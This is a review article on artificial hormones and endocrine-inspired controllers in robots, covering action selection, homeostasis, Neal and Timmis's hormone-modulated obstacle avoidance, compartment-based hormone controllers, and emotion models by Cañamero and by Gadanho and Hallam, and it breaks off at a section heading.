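# Synthetic hormones and artificial endocrine systems in autonomous emotional robots

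## What artificial hormones are and why robots were given them

An artificial hormone is a variable in a robot's controller that rises under set conditions, such as a low battery or the sight of a threat, and then fades slowly. While it lasts, it changes how other parts of the controller work, usually several at once. The name comes from animal hormones, which glands release into the blood and which act on many organs. Roboticists have used such variables since about 1990, at first to help robots choose between several needs, and later to model fear, pleasure and attachment. An artificial endocrine system consists of these variables, the rules that release them (the glands) and the points in the controller where they act (the receptors).

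### One body, two needs

A robot with several needs may be unable to meet them all at once. If the charger is at one end of a room and the only heater is at the other, driving towards one means driving away from the other. The robot has to decide what to do next and when to stop and switch to something else, a problem roboticists call action selection. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks set out what a good solution requires. The robot should not flip rapidly between incompatible behaviours. It should do what its situation calls for, such as recharging when its batteries are low but not when they are full. It should also get its job done, so a cleaning robot should leave the floor clean.

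Simple rules tend to fail at least one of these tests. A robot that always puts energy before warmth, for example, may freeze while it tops up a nearly full battery. If it instead always serves the greater need, it dithers. It leaves the food because it is slightly colder than it is hungry, warms up for a few seconds until hunger is the greater need, and then goes back to the food.

Orlando Avila-García and Lola Cañamero, in SSAISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Agents that Want and Like* (2005), describe a small robot that shows the problem in numbers. They put a Lego Mindstorms robot in an arena one metre square, where bright patches of floor stood for heat and dark patches for food. The controller kept two internal quantities, energy and temperature. Each had an ideal value of 100, and the robot "died" if either reached 0. The distance of a quantity from its ideal is its deficit, *d*,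 which the controller scales to lie between 0 and 1. The strength of the perceived cue for correcting the deficit, *c*, also lies between 0 and 1. The two combine into a motivation, *m*:

*m* = *d* + (*d* × *α* × *c*)

The weight *α*, again between 0 and 1, sets how much the cue affects motivation. Because the formula multiplies the cue by the deficit, food does not motivate a robot with a full battery, however close the food is. A deficit produces some motivation even with no cue in sight, so the robot goes searching.

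Suppose the robot is somewhat colder than it is hungry, with a temperature deficit of 0.6 and an energy deficit of 0.5, but is standing almost on top of the food. The food cue is 0.8 and the heat cue only 0.1. If the controller simply follows the stronger motivation, the choice depends on *α*:

| Weight on cues (*α*) | Motivation to feed | Motivation to warm up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Look for heat |
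| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 | Feed |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | Feed |

The robot's choice changes at an *α* of about 0.29. Below that value, it leaves food right beside it to look for heat it can barely detect, and above it, the robot stays and feeds. Feeding lowers the energy deficit while the temperature deficit rises, so the two motivations converge. With *α* at 1 and the cues unchanged, they become equal when the energy deficit has fallen to about 0.39 and the temperature deficit has risen to about 0.63. A high *α* therefore makes the robot more persistent but lets the neglected need grow.

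How long the robot can neglect its needs depends on how each activity changes its energy and temperature deficits. In Avila-García and Cañamero's design, a step spent feeding reduces the energy deficit by 1.0 and raises the temperature deficit by 0.3, while a step spent warming up reduces the temperature deficit by 1.0 and raises the energy deficit by 0.3. Searching or avoiding an obstacle adds 0.2 to both. The robot must therefore spend about 18 per cent of its time feeding and 18 per cent warming up to keep the deficits from growing. That leaves at most 64 per cent for everything else, and a controller that switches too often between the two needs will use up that time in travel.

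No single value of *α* suits every situation. Taking whatever is nearest makes sense when both deficits are small, but much less sense when one is close to the lethal limit. For *α* to change with the robot's circumstances, another variable must adjust it, and roboticists have used artificial hormones for this, among other purposes.

### Homeostasis and essential variables

The scheme of ideal values and lethal limits goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952), he sought a definition of survival that an experimenter could check by measurement. He observed that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, while a fall in systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 is quickly fatal. Blood pressure is also one of a group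 of closely linked quantities. For example, if a rat's pulse drops to zero, its breathing soon stops and its body cools to room temperature. Ashby called such quantities essential variables and said an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes none of them outside given limits.

An observer who knows no physiology can find the essential variables by disturbing one quantity after another and watching which disturbances die away and which grow until the animal has become something very different from what it was. Ashby conceded that the line between essential and inessential variables is not sharp, but thought a rough order of importance was enough.

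Homeostasis, a term Ashby took from the physiologist Walter Cannon, is the process that keeps these variables within their limits. In the textbook account, as in OpenStax's *Section Summary*, it works by negative feedback. A sensor detects a departure from the set point, a control system processes the reading, and an effector counteracts the change. Ashby's leading example was blood glucose, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If the level drops under roughly 0.07 per cent, adrenaline from the adrenal glands prompts the liver to convert stored glycogen into glucose. The drop also stimulates appetite. When glucose rises too far, the pancreas secretes more insulin, which makes the liver remove glucose from the blood. The muscles and skin also remove some, and the kidneys excrete part of the excess.

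Of the items in that list, appetite matters most for robotics, because it works through behaviour. Ashby saw no break between regulation inside the body and action outside it. A thirsty fish only has to swallow, while a thirsty antelope has to find a river, but both are correcting the same kind of deviation. He treated learned behaviour in the same way. A kitten may walk into a fire, or sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away as it flares up, which keeps its skin temperature within limits. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits.

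By that definition, a robot that drives to its charger in time is behaving adaptively. Roboticists can measure its success as viability, meaning how well and for how long it keeps its essential variables within bounds. A cat's essential variables come with its species, but a robot's designer has to choose them and may choose quantities that exist only in the program. The Lego robot's "temperature", for example, was a number that rose when the robot stood on bright floor.

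### What hormones do that nerve signals do not

In Ashby's examples, a single hormone adjusts several organs at the same time, which is the feature that later attracted roboticists. Adrenaline, released by one pair of glands, appears in his account of blood glucose and again in his account of body temperature, where it raises muscle tone and the metabolic rate in the cold.

Nerve signals are fast and electrical. They travel along particular fibres to particular targets and suit short-term actions such as moving a muscle. By contrast, Sauze and Neal (2007), in *Endocrine Inspired Modulation of Artificial Neural Networks for Mobile Robotics*, describe the endocrine system as a decentralised, low-bandwidth broadcast. Glands secrete hormones into the bloodstream, which carries them to virtually every cell in the body. Only cells with a matching receptor respond, and the strength of the response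 depends on how well the hormone fits the receptor. Binding enhances or suppresses something the cell can already do. Hormones can change behaviour within seconds, and the body may keep releasing them for months.

The broadcast itself therefore carries very little information. Its effect depends on the receivers, so a rise in a single hormone can speed up one organ and slow down another. This makes it easy for engineers to add a component, because it needs only a receptor rather than a wire from every place where the hormone might originate.

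Sauze and Neal saw a gap in robotics that matched this division of labour. The artificial neural networks that steer many robots respond well to the present moment, such as by correcting a drift off course, but cannot respond to conditions that change gradually. They were building a 3.5-metre sailing robot to stay at sea for months, and it had to balance gathering data against saving its batteries and avoiding danger. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, list a wider range of such trade-offs, including foraging versus defending a territory and exploring versus exploiting what is already known. They note that neuromodulators and hormone levels regulate many of these trade-offs in animals.

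Their pairing of the two terms reflects an overlap in the biology. Strictly speaking, a hormone comes from a gland and travels in the blood, while a neuromodulator comes from a neuron and changes how nearby circuits respond, without carrying a specific message of its own. But neurons also release substances into the blood, called neurohormones, and the same molecule can play more than one role. Both the adrenal glands and neurons in the brain secrete noradrenaline, for example. Edward Kravitz's 1988 model of hormonal control in the lobster, the direct source for the first robot hormones, allowed a hormone to come from either tissues or neurons. Avila-García and Cañamero likewise call the effect of neurohormones on the nervous system "neuromodulation".

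The distinction mostly disappears in a robot, because there is no blood and the program can deliver any variable anywhere. A difference in time scale and reach remains. Cañamero, in *Embodied Robot Models for Interdisciplinary Emotion Research* (2019), cites the neuroscientist Jean-Marc Fellous's argument that neural activity runs on a scale of milliseconds, while neuromodulation covers a large range of time scales. Fellous suggests this is part of the reason an emotion can long outlast the event that set it off.

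### The first robots with hormones

The idea that an internal state should alter a machine's response to the world is older than the robots that used hormones. Ronald Arkin, in *Moving Up the Food Chain*, traces it to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who in 1939 described an imaginary sowbug whose hunger made it readier to turn and move towards food. Tolman never built the sowbug, but the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built a mobile "turtle", described in 1953, that avoided light unless it needed a recharge. Arkin notes that the turtle had no separate variable for hunger, since the condition was part of the behaviour.

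Explicit hormones first appeared in Attila, a six-legged MIT robot with 23 actuators and 150 sensors, intended as a prototype for exploring planets without supervision. Its controller had many small behaviours, such as sleeping, standing up and swinging a leg, which competed for the same motors. *The Behavior Language* (Brooks, 1990), a manual for the programming language used on the robot, describes a "hormone system" with two layers. A *condition* is a level between 0 and 15 that any process can raise. By default it falls by one unit every 12 seconds, so a fully excited condition takes three minutes to fade. The program continually recalculates a *releaser* from the current conditions, and the releaser helps to determine which behaviours are active. Brooks drew a coarse analogy between conditions and emotions, and between releasers and hormones. This report treats the two layers together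 as an artificial hormone, because the condition provides the slow decay and the releaser provides the effect.

Brooks, in *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* (1991), describes a hormone system on the robot Attila. Its conditions had names such as drowsiness and panic, and its releasers had names such as adrenaline and "sleepine". After walking over rough ground, the robot was much more likely to react "fearfully" to a touch on its whisker, so its response to the same stimulus depended on what had happened some time earlier. Brooks counted eight properties in Kravitz's lobster model and reproduced all but one, the differences between individuals in sensitivity to a hormone, which arise from their genes or surroundings.

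Brooks expected the wiring to scale well, but he thought the number of conditions and releasers had to stay small or their interactions would become unwieldy. He also thought behaviours above the level of survival and navigation would probably need some other mechanism. At that stage Attila could do little more than walk and look after itself, and Brooks gave no measurements comparing it with a version without hormones. His paper shows that the scheme can run on a complicated machine, but not whether it made the machine better.

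In 1992, Arkin published a paper on homeostatic control for a mobile robot. According to Sauze and Neal, he used an artificial endocrine system to manage the robot's energy consumption, with hormones signalling that energy was available. They compare this to insulin, which the body secretes when blood glucose is high and which triggers the uptake of glucose from the blood. Brooks had used hormones mainly to switch behaviours on and off, whereas Arkin used them to help maintain an essential variable, as adrenaline and insulin do in Ashby's account. The paper's subtitle, "Dynamic replanning in hazardous environments", reflects the practical purpose of making a robot's plans change with its internal condition as well as with the obstacles in front of it.

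In his later essay, Arkin argued that motivations and emotions act on an agent by altering the parameters of its underlying behaviours. Not every variable that does this is a hormone. A later six-legged robot of his, modelled on the praying mantis, had a fear level that jumped to a high value when a predator came into view and returned to zero as soon as it was gone. An artificial hormone would have kept the robot wary for a while after the predator left.

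A separate line of work uses the word "hormone" without reference to emotion. Some robots consist of many units that can join into a larger body, and their designers use "hormones" as simple signals to coordinate the units without a central controller. *Modelling a hormone-inspired controller for individual- and multi-modular robotic systems* (2011) starts from homeostasis, which it identifies in single cells, higher organisms and insect colonies, where sharing out food and tasks can be seen as a super-organism regulating itself. In such a controller, steering away from a wall can be a by-product of keeping an internal quantity steady. These systems show that the mechanism is useful for coordination, but not whether it has anything to do with fear or comfort.

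### Three claims about artificial hormones

Research on emotional robots often conflates three claims that need different evidence. The most modest is that artificial hormones improve behaviour, meaning that a robot with them stays alive longer, or keeps its essential variables closer to their ideal values, than the same robot without them. Experiments can settle this for a given robot and environment if the comparison is fair. Arkin limits himself to this engineering question. He asks what "emotions", however defined, allow a robot to do that an unemotional robot cannot, and he expects them to help robots survive and interact more easily with people.

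A stronger claim is that artificial hormones model emotion. Better survival does not establish this, since a larger battery would also help a robot survive. Judging the claim requires a theory of emotion, and theories differ. Fellous holds that emotions are patterns of neuromodulation, which would make a hormone-like variable a natural way to model them. In appraisal theories, an emotion depends on how the agent evaluates an event in light of its concerns, so a chemical level might be only one component. Cañamero, who by 1997 had given simulated creatures both hormones and a set of basic emotions, warns that researchers can argue in a circle by defining emotion as a list of features, building a machine with those features, and announcing that it has emotions.

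The boldest claim is that such a system could underlie feeling, so that the robot would feel something when its stress hormone is high. Neither longer survival nor a good fit with a theory of emotional behaviour would be enough to show this. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs, whom Cañamero quotes, argues that duplicating behaviour is never enough to justify attributing feelings to a robot, and that its situation in the world and its internal makeup would also have to be similar to those of humans in relevant ways. By that standard, an internal hormone system is at least the right kind of evidence.

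## How an artificial gland releases a hormone and a network responds

Much of the later work on robot hormones builds on a few equations by Mark Neal and Jon Timmis. In *Timidity* (2003), they used a small neural network to steer a wheeled robot around an office. The network worked well in open space, but in crowded surroundings the robot came very close to objects and sometimes hit them. More cautious settings would have stopped the collisions, but the robot would then have kept its distance even where it had plenty of room, and a cleaning or mapping robot that does this misses part of the floor. Neal and Timmis therefore used a hormone to set the degree of caution, so that the robot could be more cautious in tight spaces and less cautious in open ones.

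### Release and decay

The gland adds up its sensor inputs, *x*, and multiplies the total by a release rate, *α*, to give the amount of hormone released in one time step, *r*:

*r* = *α* × (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)

This *α* is unrelated to the weight on cues in the Lego robot's formula. In the office robot, each input was 1 minus the distance to an obstacle in metres, so an obstacle 30 centimetres away gave an input of 0.7. The controller ignored anything more than a metre away. The gland therefore released more hormone when an obstacle was nearer or when more sensors detected one.

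The concentration, *c*, then changes from one step to the next as follows:

*c*(*t* + 1) = *β* × *c*(*t*) + *r*

The decay constant, *β*, is the fraction of the hormone that remains after each step, and it lies between 0 and 1. If release stops, a fraction *β*ⁿ remains after *n* steps, so the half-life is ln 0.5 / ln *β* steps.

If the sensor readings stay the same, the concentration climbs until decay removes as much in each step as the gland adds. At that point *c* = *βc* + *r*, so the steady level is *r* / (1 − *β*). The table compares a slowly decaying hormone with one that decays faster, both starting from zero.

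| Decay constant (*β*) | Half-life | Level after 5 steps of release | Steady level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34 steps | 4.8 × *r* | 50 × *r* |
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 4.1 × *r* | 10 × *r* |

After five steps near an obstacle, the two hormones are at almost the same level. If the obstacle stays, the slow hormone eventually reaches five times the level of the fast one. A robot can therefore use the slow hormone to tell a brief encounter from a crowded place, which it cannot do from a single sensor reading.

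The decay constant affects the strength of the hormone as well as its duration. A designer who wants a half-life of 30 seconds in a program that updates ten times a second needs a *β* of about 0.9977, and constant release would then raise the concentration to about 430 times *r*. To keep the hormone's effect the same, the designer would have to lower the release rate.

### What the receptors do

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It then passes the total, *u*, through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into an output between 0 and 1. Neal and Timmis placed receptors on the input connections, so that hormones multiply the weights:

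*u* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ × Πⱼ (*c*ⱼ × *S*ᵢⱼ × *M*ᵢⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of connection *i*, and the product Π runs over all the hormones, *j*. *S*ᵢⱼ is the sensitivity of the connection to the hormone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how well the hormone matches the connection's receptor. Each hormone and each receptor has a pattern of bits, and the match is 1 / (1 + the distance between the two patterns). Neal and Timmis used only identical patterns, which give a match of 1, so in practice only the concentration and the sensitivity determined a hormone's effect on a connection. The program checks each hormone against every receptor in turn instead of simulating a bloodstream.

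Multiplying the weights makes the robot react more strongly to the same readings. If the neurons that drive the two wheels have totals of 0.5 and −0.5 before the hormone acts, the sigmoid turns these into outputs of 0.62 and 0.38. With a hormone concentration of 3 and full sensitivity, the totals become 1.5 and −1.5, and the outputs become 0.82 and 0.18. The difference between the outputs grows from 0.24 to 0.64, so the robot turns much more sharply.

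Under the printed formula, however, a hormone concentration of zero makes every total zero, so every neuron outputs 0.5 whatever the sensors detect. Both wheels then receive the same command, and the robot cannot steer. With several hormones, one at zero cancels the effect of all the others. A connection with zero sensitivity to a hormone also transmits nothing, when it should be unaffected by that hormone. The "no hormone" robot in the experiment did not have this problem because Neal and Timmis disconnected the hormone from the network instead of setting its level to zero.

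*Surveying Artificial Glands in Endocrine Neural Networks Applied in Control Systems* (Milovanović, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple fix, which is to multiply each weight by 1 + (*c* × *S*). If either the concentration *c* or the sensitivity *S* is zero, the factor is 1 and the neuron works as it would without hormones. Receptors don't have to act on a network's weights. A later prey robot, for example, used the same release and decay equations to change what it perceived.

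### The timid robot

The robot in the experiment was a Pioneer 2DX with 16 sonar sensors around its edge. The sonars fed two hidden neurons, which fed two output neurons, one for each wheel. A constant extra input kept the robot moving forward when nothing was near. Neal and Timmis set the weights by hand and included no learning, so only the hormone could change how the robot responded to a given set of readings. The arena was an area of laboratory floor about six metres across, bounded by desks and chairs on two sides and walls on the other two, with openings into two short dead-end corridors.

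Neal and Timmis compared three controllers: one without the hormone, one with the hormone fixed at a high level, and one with the gland releasing it in response to the sonars. Each controller drove the robot for five runs of 22 minutes. For each run, they added up the most active sonar's closeness reading at each moment, so a low total means the robot spent little time near obstacles.

| Controller | Mean total | Lowest and highest run | Standard deviation |
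|---|---|---|---|
| No hormone | 9,972 | 7,435 to 14,421 | 2,717 |
| Fixed hormone | 3,537 | 2,514 to 4,495 | 885 |
| Varying hormone | 4,786 | 4,509 to 5,066 | 247 |

Both hormone controllers kept the robot away from obstacles far more than the plain network did. The varying hormone also gave the most consistent results, with a standard deviation of about 5 per cent of the mean, compared with 25 per cent or more for the other two. Feedback is a likely reason, because a run that brings the robot near more obstacles also releases more hormone, which makes the robot retreat sooner. Five runs are too few to be sure of this.

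On this measure alone, the fixed hormone did best. The argument for the varying hormone is that it reduced the robot's time near obstacles without stopping it from coming close to them. In a sample recording of the robot's first approach to a wall, the varying-hormone robot came about as close as the robot without the hormone and then left quickly. The robot without the hormone stayed within range of the wall a little more than twice as long as the varying-hormone robot, and three times as long as the fixed-hormone robot.

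The difference comes from the timing of the hormone. With a fixed high level, the weights are already strong when the wall first comes within range, so the robot turns away early. A varying hormone is low when the robot arrives from open space, builds up only as the robot gets close, and is still high while the robot retreats. In a corridor, nearby walls keep the level raised for a long time, and the robot avoids coming too close to them. Even so, the varying-hormone robot used about a metre of the corridor's width, compared with about 70 centimetres for the fixed-hormone robot.

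The evidence for this advantage is weaker than the evidence that the hormone reduces time near obstacles. The approach distances and corridor widths come from example runs, and wheel slip distorted the recorded paths. Neal and Timmis did not measure how much floor each controller covered, although they criticized a permanently cautious robot for missing parts of the floor. The only fixed level they tested was high, and a moderate one might have produced a similar compromise.

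### Why Neal and Timmis call it fear

Neal and Timmis also tried "trapping" the robot by blocking its sonars at very close range. At first it stopped moving forward and turned around. If they kept blocking it, its movements sped up until it was spinning on the spot at full speed. When they let it go, it headed erratically towards open space and turned violently away from anything in its way. It took a couple of minutes to calm down.

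The equations predict this behaviour, because constant strong input drives the concentration up towards its steady level, and the concentration then takes time to fall. Onlookers, however, saw distress, and some asked the experimenters to "leave the poor thing alone". Neal and Timmis described the episode only informally and were uneasy about people projecting emotions onto the robot.

Neal and Timmis base their own case for the word "emotional" on a cognitive theory of emotion that they trace back to Aristotle, in which emotions arise from beliefs about the state of the world and about what may happen as a result. They argue that the control system as a whole "believes" that a nearby object presents a risk of collision. The gland responds by releasing the hormone, which makes the robot behave timidly. They admit that they are not entirely comfortable with calling the state of a few neurons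 a belief.

They also considered the view, often attributed to Descartes and Hume, that emotions are feelings which accompany behaviour without causing it. They rejected it because it seemed to require a robot that could report its feelings, and because it left emotion with no influence on action. Another candidate was the behaviourist John Watson's definition of emotion as an inherited pattern of bodily change, especially in the viscera and glands. They liked its biological level of description but saw problems with requiring the pattern to be inherited.

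On this account, "fear" means a state that is caused by danger and makes behaviour more cautious for a while. The robot has such a state, but the belief in the argument is minimal. The gland only adds up sonar readings, so it would release as much hormone for an empty cardboard box as for a concrete pillar at the same distance. The experiment shows that the hormone changes behaviour in a way that resembles timidity. It does not test whether the cognitive theory correctly describes the robot, and Neal and Timmis do not claim that the theory is the only or best description.

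### Hormones that spread through the body

The office robot's hormone had a single level across the whole network. In *Modelling a Hormone-Based Robot Controller*, Schmickl and Crailsheim instead let the concentration differ in different parts of the robot. Their artificial homeostatic hormone system has no neural network, and hormones drive the motors directly. The controller divides a two-wheeled robot into three virtual compartments. The left one contains the left distance sensor and motor, and the right one contains the right sensor and motor. The middle one has no sensor or motor and delays the spread of hormone between the two sides.

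Each compartment produces 20 units of hormone per step and loses 10 per cent of what it holds. This loss corresponds to a decay constant of 0.9, so the steady-level formula gives a resting concentration of 20 / (1 − 0.9), or 200. Each motor receives 0.05 times the concentration in its own compartment. At the resting concentration, both motors receive 10, so the robot drives straight ahead.

When a sensor reading exceeds 40, the controller adds hormone to that sensor's compartment at every step, in units equal to the reading. Hormone also flows between neighbouring compartments, at one eighth of the difference between them per step. If the left sensor gives a steady reading of 70, the concentrations settle at about 613 on the left, 384 in the middle and 302 on the right. The left motor then receives about 31 and the right motor about 15, so the robot speeds up and curves to the right, away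 from the obstacle. Once its path is clear, the concentrations fall back towards 200.

In a simulation with 20 per cent sensor noise, a robot using this controller avoided most obstacles and freed itself after each of its several collisions. The controller's main weakness was that the robot could not turn without moving forward. Schmickl and Crailsheim therefore tried separate hormones for obstacles on the left and on the right. Each hormone drove the motor on its own side and held back the other motor, so the wheels could turn in opposite directions and the robot could spin on the spot. The improved robot hit nothing in a test run of 10,000 steps through a cluttered arena.

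The decay rate has a large effect on this kind of controller. Schmickl and Crailsheim varied the loss per step between 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent, which by the same formula raises the resting concentration from 400 to 20,000. The higher concentration makes the robot drive much faster, but changes the ratio of its wheel speeds, and so how sharply it turns, much less. Random sensor errors of up to 50 per cent hardly disturbed the motors, because the hormone averages them out. *Modelling a hormone-inspired controller for individual- and multi-modular robotic systems* adds that this holds only for errors that fluctuate on a different time scale from the hormone. A sensor that reads too high for a long time has the same effect as a real obstacle.

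The compartments can also be separate machines. Hamann, Stradner and colleagues (2010), in *Artificial Hormone Reaction Networks*, simulated a chain of five hinged modules that had to learn to move along together. All five ran the same controller, and hormones spread from each module to its neighbours. The modules could still take on different roles because sensor readings at the ends of the chain differed from those in the middle. The hormones could also raise or lower one another's levels, and simulated evolution set the strengths of these effects.

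### Glands that learn and limit themselves

In all these designs, the conditions that release a hormone stay fixed while the robot runs. Timmis, Neal and Thorniley (2009), in *An adaptive neuro-endocrine system for robotic systems*, built real robots that learned new conditions while running. Teerakittikul, in a thesis on artificial hormone networks, explains how the system works. Collision sensors make a gland release a hormone called "Desire to Avoid". Proximity sensors, which normally only steer the robot, connect to the same gland through weights that can change. A Hebbian learning rule strengthens a connection when both of its ends are active at the same time. Since a robot that hits an obstacle is also close to it, the two kinds of sensor tend to be active together, and the proximity weights grow. Eventually, proximity alone can release the hormone.

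The robot learned this association in an arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. The learning changes what triggers the hormone but not how the hormone affects the network. In other designs, the receptors' sensitivity changes with experience.

A hormone that decays slowly can also build up until it overwhelms everything else. Timmis, Murray and Neal (2010), in *A Neural-Endocrine Architecture for Foraging in Swarm Robotic Systems*, prevent this by dividing the amount released by 1 plus the current concentration. Suppose *β* is 0.98 and the gland would otherwise release 1 unit per step. The concentration then settles at about 6.6 instead of 50. Four times as much stimulation raises it to about 13.7 instead of 200.

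Timmis and colleagues used this rule in a simulated swarm that collected rubbish and had to recharge. Behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and looking for a charging station each had their own network and hormone, and the program added together the motor commands from all the networks. A behaviour with a high hormone level therefore influenced the robot's movement more. A network is silenced when its hormone concentration is zero, which was a flaw in the single-network robot but is useful here because it stops an irrelevant behaviour from affecting the motors. The hormones thus provide a gradual form of action selection. Some actions bypassed the hormones. Picking up a piece of rubbish, for example, took complete control of the motors until the robot succeeded or failed.

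Glands can also regulate one another. Teerakittikul's design gives each gland two kinds of input. Signal inputs determine how much hormone it releases, while control inputs can block, permit, weaken or strengthen the release. Because the control input can be another hormone, a designer can link glands into a network. In *Once More Unto the Breach … Towards Artificial Homeostasis?*, Neal and Timmis had already proposed glands that respond to other hormones, as part of a larger plan for controllers that grow. In that plan, an artificial immune system would remove newly added components unless a "fitness hormone" showed that the robot was doing well. Teerakittikul notes that nobody had tested the full combination in practice.

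Recent designs use artificial glands in systems other than robots. Milovanović and colleagues survey glands that help control cranes, anti-lock brakes and magnetic levitation. In *S-AI-Recursive* (2026), a hormone is a number between 0 and 1 that changes how readily specialised software agents become active. In *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), simulated agents need food and contact with others, and signals modelled on cortisol and oxytocin adjust the settings the agents use to regulate those needs.

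*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) uses a different decay rule. It gives agents based on language models a simulated cortisol level, standing in for guilt, that jumps after a forbidden action and then falls by 1 unit per turn. The condition levels in Brooks's Attila also fell by a fixed amount. A hormone that decays this way reaches zero after a predictable time, whereas one that loses a fixed fraction never quite does. But decay by a fixed amount does not speed up as the level rises, so if release averages more than 1 unit per turn, the level climbs until it reaches a cap, which *Survival at Any Cost?* sets at 10.

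## Hormones tied to named emotions in two early systems

Neal and Timmis built a hormone into their office robot and then argued that the result deserved the name "fear". Two earlier projects started from the emotions instead. In 1997, Cañamero gave simulated creatures a set of basic emotions that worked alongside hormones. Around the same time, Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam at the University of Edinburgh began giving a simulated robot emotions to help it learn. In their survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) count both projects among the field's initial work.

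### The creatures of Gridland

Cañamero's *Modeling Motivations and Emotions as a Basis for Intelligent Behavior* (1997) describes the first stage of an experiment whose phases roughly match stages in an infant's cognitive development. The creature at this stage is a "newborn", so bodily needs and basic emotions drive most of its behaviour. The design follows the "Society of Mind", Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is made of many simple parts, none of which is intelligent by itself. Cañamero also wrote a technical report on the approach that year, *A hormonal model of emotions for behavior control*.

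The creatures lived in a two-dimensional world called Gridland. It contained resources they had to consume to survive, obstacles that blocked the way to those resources, and objects of various other shapes. Friendly members of their own kind moved around in it, and so did hostile agents that could injure and kill them. The world kept changing while a creature decided what to do, which made action selection harder than in the Lego robot's arena.

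Each creature had a simulated physiology of essential variables, and motivations that arose from its needs. Its behaviours were either consummatory or appetitive, a distinction used in the study of animal behaviour. Consummatory behaviours, such as eating, satisfy a need directly, while appetitive behaviours, such as searching for food, put the animal in a position to satisfy it.

The physiology also included general hormones, which excited or inhibited the whole system, and specific hormones, which acted only on particular receptors and could affect different receptors in different ways. With both kinds, an emotion can make a creature more active overall and also change selected parts of its controller.

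Cañamero gave each basic emotion its own triggering conditions and effects so that it would serve a particular function. She followed the psychologist Nico Frijda, who sees emotions as ways of changing or maintaining an agent's relationship with its surroundings. On his account, anger blocks interference from the environment, and fear protects the agent against it. Sadness stops or delays an activity the agent is not prepared for, and anxiety reduces the risks of dealing with something unknown.

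Anger illustrates how these parts could work together. Suppose another creature keeps blocking a hungry creature's way to food. The interference triggers anger, and hormone levels rise. General hormones make the hungry creature more active, while specific hormones adjust the parts of its controller that have matching receptors. If it then drives the other creature off and eats, its essential variables move back towards their ideal values, so anger of this strength is adaptive in Ashby's sense.

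Too much anger had the opposite effect. Cañamero recalls that a very angry creature could bump into things and harm itself. Strong anger could also disrupt the neural network that the creature used to recognise objects by changing the network's parameters for the worse. This adaptive resonance theory (ART) network compared each new input with its stored categories and accepted a category if the match was close enough. If anger made the network accept looser matches, for example, the creature might treat two different objects as the same. Cañamero describes the result as a "confused" state in which the creature could interact with the wrong object.

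These failures occur because a hormone affects many parts of the controller, and a level that suits one part may be too high for another. For example, a level that makes a creature move forcefully enough to get past a rival may also make it recognise objects less accurately.

### What a designed emotion cannot show

Cañamero later identified a strength and a weakness in this approach. The strength is that the designer can adjust every parameter, and so can use the model to make concrete predictions about when an emotion helps. For instance, an experimenter could make anger stronger and measure how long the creatures survive with and without hostile neighbours.

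Cañamero decided in advance which emotions the creatures would have and what each would do, so the model cannot explain how features of emotion might emerge from other processes or arise as a side effect of them. It also cannot show the smallest set of mechanisms that would produce emotion-like behaviour. Gridland's complexity also makes it hard to trace a creature's behaviour to any one mechanism. Cañamero concludes that a model in which emotions emerge would be better suited to these questions.

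Fellous similarly advises roboticists against building emotions as separate, specialised modules, arguing that such modules cannot capture the range of emotions, their different time scales or their interactions with cognition. Gridland partly meets this standard because its hormones act across the controller, but it still has distinct emotional subsystems.

The model can still test whether anger helps a creature survive, even though a designer put the anger there. But the creature's behaviour is weak evidence about what anger is for in animals, because Cañamero built Frijda's answer into it. A successful creature would show at most that emotions with these functions are useful in a world like Gridland.

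### Emotion as a loop through the body

In Gadanho and Hallam's survival task, a simulated robot had to keep its energy at an adequate level in an environment with obstacles and energy sources. It had three built-in behaviours (avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls) and had to learn when to use each one.

The robot learned by reinforcement, trying different choices and receiving a number that scored each outcome. It used Q-learning, a version of this method that estimates the long-term value of each choice in each situation. Neural networks stored these estimates, which saved memory and sped up learning but could introduce errors. In most such systems, a designer writes the rule that produces the score. In the robot described in *Robot Learning Driven by Emotions* (Gadanho and Hallam, 2001), an emotion system produced the score and also determined when the robot should reconsider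 its current behaviour.

Their emotion model drew on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who describes an emotion as a change in the body's state and a feeling as the monitoring of that state. In the robot, both are numbers, and calling one a "feeling" does not imply that the robot feels anything. Sensations from the robot's body contribute to its feelings, which determine its emotions. The emotions release hormones, which in turn alter the feelings.

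A simplified version of the loop shows why an emotional state persists. Suppose a feeling of pain is the sum of a sensation and a hormone, and the hormone has a decay constant of 0.9. After the robot hits a wall and backs away, the sensation drops to zero, but the hormone is still at 0.5, and so is the feeling. With no further release, the feeling would halve about every 6.6 steps. But the feeling also sustains the emotion, which releases more hormone. If each step adds 5 per cent of the current feeling, the fraction that remains rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and the half-life roughly doubles, to 13.5 steps. If each step added 10 per cent, release would balance decay, and the pain would never fade unless some other sensation counteracted it.

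The office robot had no such feedback loop, so its hormone faded at its usual rate once the robot was in open space. Gadanho and Hallam's loop can make an emotion last longer without slowing the hormone's decay, but the feedback must be weak enough for the emotion to end.

The loop also distinguishes Gadanho and Hallam's robot from the creatures of Gridland. Gridland's hormones were part of the simulated body, but the effects of anger that Cañamero singles out are on movement and on the recognition of objects outside the body, so that an angry creature could mistake one object for another. In Gadanho and Hallam's robot, a hormone could keep a feeling high after the sensation behind it had ended, causing the robot to misperceive its own condition. Emotion thus changed the robot's interoception and, through it, the robot's behaviour.

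A lingering feeling can stop the robot from turning straight back into the wall, but the robot may also go on responding to a danger it has already escaped.

### Which uses of emotion helped

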